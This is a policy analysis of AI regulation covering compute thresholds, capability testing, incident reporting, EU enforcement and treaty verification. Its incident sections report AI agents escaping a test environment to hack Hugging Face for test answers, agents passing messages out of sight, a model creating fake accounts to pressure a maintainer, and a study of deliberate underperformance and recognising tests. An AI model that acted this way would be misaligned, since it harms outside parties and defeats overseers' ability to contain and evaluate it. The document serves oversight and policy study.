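Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the amount falls by a factor of g every year, it takes 1/log₁₀(g) years to fall tenfold. When g is 3, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 10^25 in two years and one month. By then, a company could build a model as capable as Heron was at its release with compute below or close to the EU's threshold.

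*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of g that look similar. Epoch AI found that the compute required halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen five- to tenfold a year, and estimated a threefold annual improvement after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. That estimate is based on the cost of running models, which need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

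MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, looked at the least compute any model had so far used to reach each level of ability. Weighting the levels by the author's judgement gives a sixtyfold fall in that compute each year, while the median fall is about sixteenfold.

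| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute halves every eight months | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| Price of running models, adjusted | 3 times | 25 months |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 20 months |
| Catching up, median | 16 times | 10 months |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months |

Threefold is probably the best single figure for progress in training methods. But a regulator needs to know how soon a follower can cheaply match today's best models, which is closer to what MIRI measured. Followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and train on their models' outputs. They can also tune a model to do well on popular tests, which would exaggerate how far they have caught up. MIRI's high figure depends on subjective weights, so building a law around it would be unwise. But it does suggest that two years is closer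 to the maximum useful life of a threshold than to the average.

The leaders are also using more compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers combine the two trends into "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. With fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A regulator who counted only operations would see just the fourfold growth.

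### How many models are above each line

Around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25, including only those that developers had disclosed. Where a developer had not published enough detail, Epoch AI estimated compute from the model's test scores. Image and video models have no standard tests, so for these it relied on users' preferences and what it knew of each company's resources. Very few models were above 10^26 at that time, though xAI's Grok 3 probably was.

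The number of models above the EU's threshold must now be much higher. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it in the following months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the research centre GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. The ranges are wide because they depend on guesses about how much companies will spend and how they will divide that spending among models.

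Three hundred models would be a heavy load for the AI Office if each needed a serious review, although many would come from the same few providers and could share much of their paperwork. The growth would also extend the Sanders-Casar pause, which is aimed at the frontier, to models several years behind it. Epoch AI concludes that governments must either raise compute thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models.

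### Can anyone see a jump coming?

A model's overall performance is fairly predictable. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute to forecast GPT-4's final error rate in predicting text. It also forecast GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems. The Commission's guidelines let providers use forecasts like these to argue that a model will not be among the most advanced.

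Particular skills are harder to forecast, partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If its chance of success at each step is p, its chance of completing the task is p^20. That chance is 12% at p = 0.9, 36% at p = 0.95, and 82% at p = 0.99. A small, steady improvement at each step looks like a sudden jump when evaluators check only whether the model finished the task. In 2023, researchers at Stanford argued that many of the sudden jumps in the literature came from this kind of scoring.

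Testers can therefore get some warning by scoring each step of a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure separately. But the threat from Heron could still rise very quickly while its skill at each step improves steadily, because a person who wants to make a pathogen needs the whole procedure to work.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method for detecting faster progress across many abilities. The method places models and tests on a single scale, using a formula like the one METR uses for time horizons. A model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. Researchers can then compare models that took different tests, extend the trend forward and look for a sudden acceleration. The method is better suited to detecting an acceleration than predicting one, because researchers can only find it after developers have built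 and tested the models responsible.

The method also gives each model a single score, which can hide how well it performs on the skills that most concern a regulator. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September 2026, at 166, but did not lead on software engineering. A regulator worried about hacking might have chosen the wrong model if it tested only the one with the highest score.

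### Testing the model directly

Under the AI Act, the Commission should judge high-impact capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". In 2025, the EU's Joint Research Centre published studies on what these might be. One study, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining several tests into one score. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, sets the weight of each test, and the authority chooses a reference model whose score serves as the threshold.

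This method would catch a model like DeepSeek's V3, which was more capable than one would expect from its compute. But the tests become less useful as models improve. The study's examples include HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the hardest questions from a collection of competition mathematics. Leading models now get nearly all of these right, so the scores no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. An authority that used this method would have to keep finding harder tests.

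General ability is also not the same as danger. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study in the series, suggests a double trigger that adds tests for specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It acknowledges that such tests are still in development. The American benchmark measures one such risk directly. Keeping it secret makes it harder for companies to train their models to the test, but also prevents outsiders from checking the benchmark's quality.

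A more basic difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at this.

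A model's ability to recognise a test matters because models do not always do their best. In 2024 Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet some arithmetic problems. When the model had read that a high score would lead its developer to remove its arithmetic skills, its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The experiment shows that a model can fail on purpose, which is a serious problem for any law that exempts models with low scores. However, the set-up was artificial, and the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary testing.

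A high score on a capability test is much better evidence of what a model can do than a low one. If Heron breaks into a well-defended network, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the testers may have used the wrong tools. Test results therefore justify adding a model to a regime better than they justify removing one. Training compute is more reliable in this respect, because a model's behavior in a test cannot change the number of operations used to train it.

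### Company size and verbal definitions

A revenue threshold is easy to check and protects universities and small firms from rules they could not afford to follow. But revenue is a very poor measure of a model's abilities and lags behind them, which is why California also gives smaller developers of frontier models a few duties. The EU considers reach when deciding whether to designate a model, and the AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

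Definitions in words have an advantage over numerical ones because better algorithms don't make them obsolete. A system that can defeat the police will be just as dangerous if it takes a hundredth of the compute to train. But a developer can't calculate in advance whether a model will meet such a definition. The American test of beating people "in most domains or tasks" requires a list of domains and a decision about which people to compare the system with, since an AI may be better than the average lawyer but worse than the best one.

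ControlAI's draft for the UK supports its definition with measurements of dangerous skills, though these would not be conclusive evidence. It also calls for monitoring computing power but sets no limit on it. Large suppliers would have to keep records of their customers and regularly report their total capacity and the share going to each of the biggest customers. Officials might then notice an unusually large training run even if the developer did not disclose it.

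### Who can move the line, and in which direction?

| Trigger | Who can change it | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 10^25 | European Commission | A delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block |
| SB 53, 10^26 and $500 million | California Legislature | A new law |
| Sanders-Casar bill, 10^25 | Head of the proposed Department of AI | A decision by the department |
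| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 10^26 | Secretary of Energy | Proposing a new definition by rule |
| UK draft, list of dangerous skills | Home Secretary | Regulations; Parliament must approve any additional skill |
| US benchmark for hacking | Director of the National Security Agency | The director's own decision |

A delegated act lets the Commission change certain details of a law without reopening the whole text. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission could therefore change the threshold within a year. California is likely to be slower, although from 2027 its Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions need updating.

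Article 51 says that the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the figure was still 10^25 in the Commission's July 2026 text of the article. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had proposed regular reviews in a study for the Joint Research Centre. In February 2026 the Commission put a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which could have made up for some of the weaknesses of compute as a measure. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

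Compute thresholds are hard to set partly because there are good reasons both to raise and to lower them. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise with the compute they use. If that compute grows fourfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations would reach 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. But a threshold meant to cover every model that can help a novice make a pathogen should fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, the same threshold would drop to 1.1 × 10^25 over that period. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 140.

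The AI Act's wording favours raising the threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. This is sensible for risks that shrink as society adapts. Once Heron has been available for two years, software makers should have fixed many of the weaknesses it can find. But instructions for making a pathogen will be about as dangerous in 2028 as they are now, and by then many more companies will be able to afford a model that can provide such instructions.

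GovAI also considers a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Its median forecast is that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, and officials would not have to update the threshold. But one company could raise the threshold for everybody. If a rival trained a model with twenty times Heron's compute, the rules would no longer cover Heron, even though it would be no safer than before.

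The EU would do better to separate the two aims. It could keep a low compute threshold, at 10^25 FLOP or even lower, and require only a notification and a short set of tests for the most dangerous abilities. The full duties would apply to a model if the tests found those abilities or if its training compute put it near the frontier. Most of the extra models covered would require at most a few weeks of work from their developers, and a small model with strong biology skills would not be exempt just because it was cheap to train.

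A training run can last for months, so if officials can change thresholds quickly, a developer that starts a run legally could face a new threshold before it finishes. In the EU this would mean additional duties. Under the Sanders-Casar bill it could mean stopping work, and under the British draft a new dangerous skill could expose the developer to prosecution. The harsher the consequences, the stronger the case for making officials publish their reasons and for giving developers notice before a new threshold applies to a run already under way.

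## Reporting incidents and stopping a model

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. These accidents were the first real trial of the rules on reporting incidents and stopping a model.

### How soon must a developer report?

| Regime | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| AI Act | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
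| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| Hiroshima code | None |
| OpenAI's own pledge | 6 to 12 days |

Under the Code of Practice, the reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was, or probably was, involved in an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the American deadlines. OpenAI set its own in September, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026).

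The G7's reporting system collects information from companies about their procedures once a year, but not reports of individual accidents. The OECD runs a separate public monitor of AI incidents, which includes an entry called *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). But an AI wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views.

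The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. In California, a model's escape from its developer's control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring counts only if the model does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta think that no escape so far has clearly met it.

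A reporting deadline that starts on discovery can also allow long delays. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. If the tip had counted as an incident, the company could still have met a 15-day deadline that began on discovery, although the police had the false tip for more than two months.

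The US federal government defines incidents more broadly, but only in voluntary guidance. The guidance followed Anthropic's disclosure in October that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website instead of a practice copy. A White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published recommended practices. Hoefer explains that these practices cover any significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's controls, even if it affects nobody outside the company. They also cover near misses, which could warn officials before anyone is harmed.

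### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for answers to the test. They gained access to some of Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories.

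Two models took part. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and the other, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage.

The UK AI Security Institute also had an accident that month. Its report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and it says no harm resulted. In later replays, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

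Anthropic called this behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). Britain has no law that requires developers to report incidents, and such laws fit this case poorly because the developer was not running the test.

### Who learned what, and when

| Date in 2026 | What people learned | Who learned it, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
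| Late May | Agents in training were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI, from its own observations |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were probing OpenAI's internal network | OpenAI's on-call staff, from a security alert |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal system | OpenAI's incident responders, from another alert |
| 16 July | An AI agent of unknown origin had broken into Hugging Face | The public, from Hugging Face |
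| 20 July | The agent was probably OpenAI's | Hugging Face, from OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | The public, from OpenAI's website |
| By 31 July | OpenAI and Anthropic had both had incidents | The European Commission, from the companies |
| 26 August | OpenAI had missed earlier warnings | The public, from OpenAI's technical report |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board | The public, from OpenAI |
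| 11 September | OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a software registry, in May | The public, from independent researchers |
| October | Details of the British test | The public, from the AI Security Institute |

After the June alert, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the July alert, the company took the affected system offline and fixed some weaknesses, then resumed its hacking tests two days later. The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner based on some early signals.

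Hugging Face found the intruder before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and announced it publicly the next day. OpenAI would have met any of the deadlines above, so a shorter deadline would not have changed this disclosure.

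Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reported. But a Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public, according to an unsigned news report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Both accounts could be true, since the Commission may have known while Parliament did not. Even on the official's account, though, the EU depended on the companies to tell it.

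Other disclosures were much slower. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed an inbox for the general public. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

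### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. One dispute concerns the Act's exception for testing before a product goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exception probably exempts the break-in from the reporting duty. The small-business association DIGITAL SME points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so its provider had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents.

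DIGITAL SME's argument holds for GPT-5.6 Sol, but if OpenAI had happened to test only the research prototype, the law might not have covered the same break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) likewise conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

It is also unclear whether the incident was "serious". The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Stealing code from a technology company may not fit any of these categories. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and the Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report one, but neither text can change the Act's definition.

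OpenAI seems to read the duty narrowly. The Commission confirmed that the company had not filed a formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a weakness. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report the Austrian wiki incident either, while the German site KIberblick says it did.

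GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* proposes to make near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Such protection would help because companies have reason to hold back if a regulator or an opponent in court can use an honest report to show what they knew. The protection should not cover the accident itself, because a company could then escape responsibility for careless testing by reporting it quickly.

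### What the AI Office can do

The Commission has had four main powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, which it exercises through the AI Office.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
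| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office would normally begin by asking the provider questions. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, the office can test the model. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can require new safeguards against such a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

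Before using Article 93, the AI Office usually talks to the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Article 93 refers to "requesting" measures, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores a request, refuses access to a model, or gives incomplete or misleading answers.

Losing access to the European market would probably cost the largest developers far more than the fine. But once a provider has published a model's weights, a recall cannot remove the copies others have made.

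The break-in at Hugging Face happened three weeks before these powers began. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so a fine for the break-in itself seems unlikely. But the Commission could fine OpenAI for giving a misleading answer to a question the Commission has asked since August, or for continuing failures in its risk management.

### What it has done so far

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received requests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. KIberblick reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had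 received one.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The requests concerned Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

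The Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still gathering information late that month. The Commission had not announced a fine or restricted a model.

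The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. That is roughly one for each company that received a request in August. By late September the Office's safety unit had about 40, according to *The New York Times*, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Office has some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which in September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

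Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was not at the level he would like. Campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about compute and test results. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) says Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

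Four months is short for an investigation that could lead to a large fine, since the company has a right to defend itself and can go to court, but it is long given how quickly new models appear. The AI Office should therefore decide quickly whether a model is safe to leave on the market, and take longer over penalties.

### When a company stops its own model

OpenAI shut down the research prototype without a government order. It stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, five days after connecting its agents to Hugging Face. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. The European Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers, and California's law gave the state no power to stop the model.

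Two months later OpenAI shelved a commercial product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

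This is good evidence that a company can stop a valuable model for safety reasons before anyone outside the company has used it. No regulator could have acted as early, because none had the test results. Anthropic had also held back Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year, and Huxiu recalls that many people suspected that decision was hype.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that companies would do the same without outside pressure. OpenAI made the decision while European officials were asking questions and journalists were uncovering further incidents. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that had no replacement ready, or whose rival was about to release a similar model, would have found the choice much harder. OpenAI also set the standard that the model failed, and it could lower that standard next time.

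The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it. When they introduced it, they cited the break-in at Hugging Face as an example of AI evading human control. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report only a short list of events, and only when they happen outside structured testing. OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report the break-in. The bill's draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which may explain the mismatch.

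### What a licence or a ban might have changed

No G7 country had a licensing law or a ban on advanced AI in July 2026, so any answer is inference.

Requiring a licence to release a model would probably have changed nothing at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol would already have had its licence. The requirement might even lead to more tests of this kind, since an authority would want to know how well a model can attack computer systems before approving it.

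A licence for training and testing could have helped more. The authority could have set conditions for isolating models and required OpenAI to stop after the alert on 5 July and ask for permission to continue. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July and its models reached the internet the next day, so a compulsory halt of even a week might have prevented the break-in. This assumes staff would have recognised how serious the alert was, but OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not then understand the significance of the messages between agents.

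A duty to report near misses might have achieved some of the same benefit without a licence. If the deadline had run from 5 July, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 8 July and a five-day rule by 10 July, both before the break-in began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. The authority would still have needed someone to read the report and the power to halt the test within a day or two.

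The Sanders-Casar bill would probably have made both OpenAI models illegal, because it bans models that can get around restrictions to hack into computers. If OpenAI had obeyed such a law from the start, there would have been no models to escape. But a developer may have to run a dangerous test to learn that a model has this ability, so the ban would work best if the bill's pause had already stopped training. ControlAI's British draft covers only activities in the UK, so it would not have applied to a test that OpenAI ran in the United States.

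In the British accident, a public body was running the test and had left the model connected to the internet. A licensing authority would have to run or commission similar tests, and officials enforcing a ban would need them to find out which models were illegal. Either law should therefore set containment rules for government testers as well as for companies.

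## Enforcing rules across borders

Companies train the most capable models in a few countries, but people use them almost everywhere. If the European Commission ordered Heron off the EU market, its provider could keep running it in California, and a criminal in a third country could use it to break into a hospital in Milan. Every form of AI regulation has this problem, because a government's powers mostly stop at its borders.

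Rules are easier to enforce across borders because computing power is concentrated in a few countries. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three quarters of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it had tracked was in the United States, and about 15% in China. These two governments could therefore control most large training runs. But if either stays out of an agreement, the agreement will not cover many of the most important models.

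### How far each regime reaches

| Regime | Whom it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based | Models that stay abroad, even if someone uses them against Europeans |
| National ban or pause | Developers working in that country | The same work in another country |
| Hiroshima code | Nobody in law; companies can choose to follow it | Any company that stays out or breaks its promises |
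| US export controls on chips | Buyers of advanced chips in many countries | Smuggled chips and chips that a country makes for itself |
| Treaty | Developers in the member states | Other countries, unless members put pressure on them |

The EU's influence abroad comes from the size of its market. A foreign company must appoint a representative in the EU before it sells a model with systemic risk there, which gives the AI Office someone to question. The company may take the same precautions everywhere, because testing one model properly is cheaper than maintaining a separate version for Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

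A company can also avoid EU rules by not offering its products there. In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Fines are hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. When the Dutch data protection authority fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. Most frontier developers have many European customers, so the AI Act is easier to enforce against them than against Clearview.

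A national ban has a shorter reach. Britain could stop Google DeepMind from training a model in London, but Google could move the project to California.

American export controls reach much further abroad, because they cover many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In November 2026 the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The United States uses these controls to stay ahead of China. Treaty members could use similar controls to keep chips away from countries that refused to join.

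### What a treaty ban would need

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable AI until it could continue without catastrophic risk. The proposal is closer to a pause with very demanding conditions than to a permanent prohibition.

The draft limits training by compute:

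| Operations used in training | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Allowed | Small research models |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed if declared and monitored | GPT-3 (2020), about 3 × 10^23 |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | DeepSeek's V3, about 3.3 × 10^24; Heron, 1.4 × 10^26 |

A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of an existing model. People could keep using today's models, and the treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for work such as medical AI.

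These limits are far stricter than anything in the American or British bills. The Sanders-Casar pause would start at ten times the compute at which the treaty bans training altogether. MIRI set the limit so low because training keeps getting more efficient.

For the same reason, the draft also bans research that would make training more efficient or help developers evade inspection. This ban is probably the draft's weakest part, because developing a better training method may take only a laptop, which is much easier to hide than a large data centre. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services, and democracies would have to punish people for publishing some kinds of computer science.

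The treaty also requires a register of chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group that stayed just below the limit could not train a banned model in a useful time. It could, however, reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, in 18 days.

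Members could respond to a breach with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military attacks on data centres, including those in countries outside the treaty. The threat might deter a small country, but it is much less credible against the United States or China, since an attack on either could start a nuclear war. Between those two, the treaty would have to depend on each being able to detect a breach by the other early enough to restart its own AI work.

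MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. It believes the draft would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but warns that AI progress could make the draft less effective.

### Could inspectors find a hidden training run?

The answer depends mainly on the size of the training run. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. Dividing the compute needed to train a model by that figure gives the number of chips a cheating government would have to hide. The power estimates below allow 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling.

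| Size of hidden run | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24, the draft treaty's limit | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10^25, the EU's threshold | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 1.4 × 10^26, Heron | 45,000 | 63 megawatts |

Satellite pictures and electricity records could probably reveal the building where a company was training Heron. But 320 chips would fit in a large room and use about as much power as a big supermarket. A low limit gives more protection if everyone obeys it, but it also makes cheating much harder to detect.

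A complete register of chips would solve much of this. New chips are fairly easy to count because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, but chips already sold are harder to trace. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the chips were as fast as H100s, even 10,000 would be enough for about 30 simultaneous training runs at the treaty's limit.

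Inspectors also need to know what the registered chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a method:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a snapshot of the weights of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps records of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that the developer's records account for the snapshots.

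Random checks are powerful because inspectors need only one chip that took part in an illegal run. If a fraction f of the chips took part and inspectors check n of them, the chance of missing the run is roughly

(1 − f)^n

If 2% of a data centre's registered chips were used in a violation, checking 150 at random leaves about a 5% chance of missing all of them. The same sample size works for a data centre of any size, but inspectors cannot use this method to find chips that are missing from the register.

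*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of these at once. But many of the devices did not exist yet or had not been tested against serious attempts to break them, so Baker and colleagues concluded only that governments could "eventually" verify compliance.

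Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many small sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is above MIRI's proposed threshold for monitoring but well below its proposed threshold for a ban. Ordinary internet connections slow training, so distributed runs are a bigger threat to a low compute limit than to a high one.

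Even perfect monitoring could not stop a country from ending its cooperation. The treaty lets people keep using existing models, so large data centres would stay in operation, and a government could expel the inspectors and start training on the same chips within days. With 45,000 H100s, it could have a model like Heron three months later. Other countries would know what was happening but would have very little time to agree on a response.

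### Lessons from biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or keeping biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

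Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. AI companies and governments could make both objections to inspections of data centres.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a more encouraging precedent. Members must declare their weapons and many of their civilian chemical plants, which inspectors visit under rules that protect trade secrets. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes.

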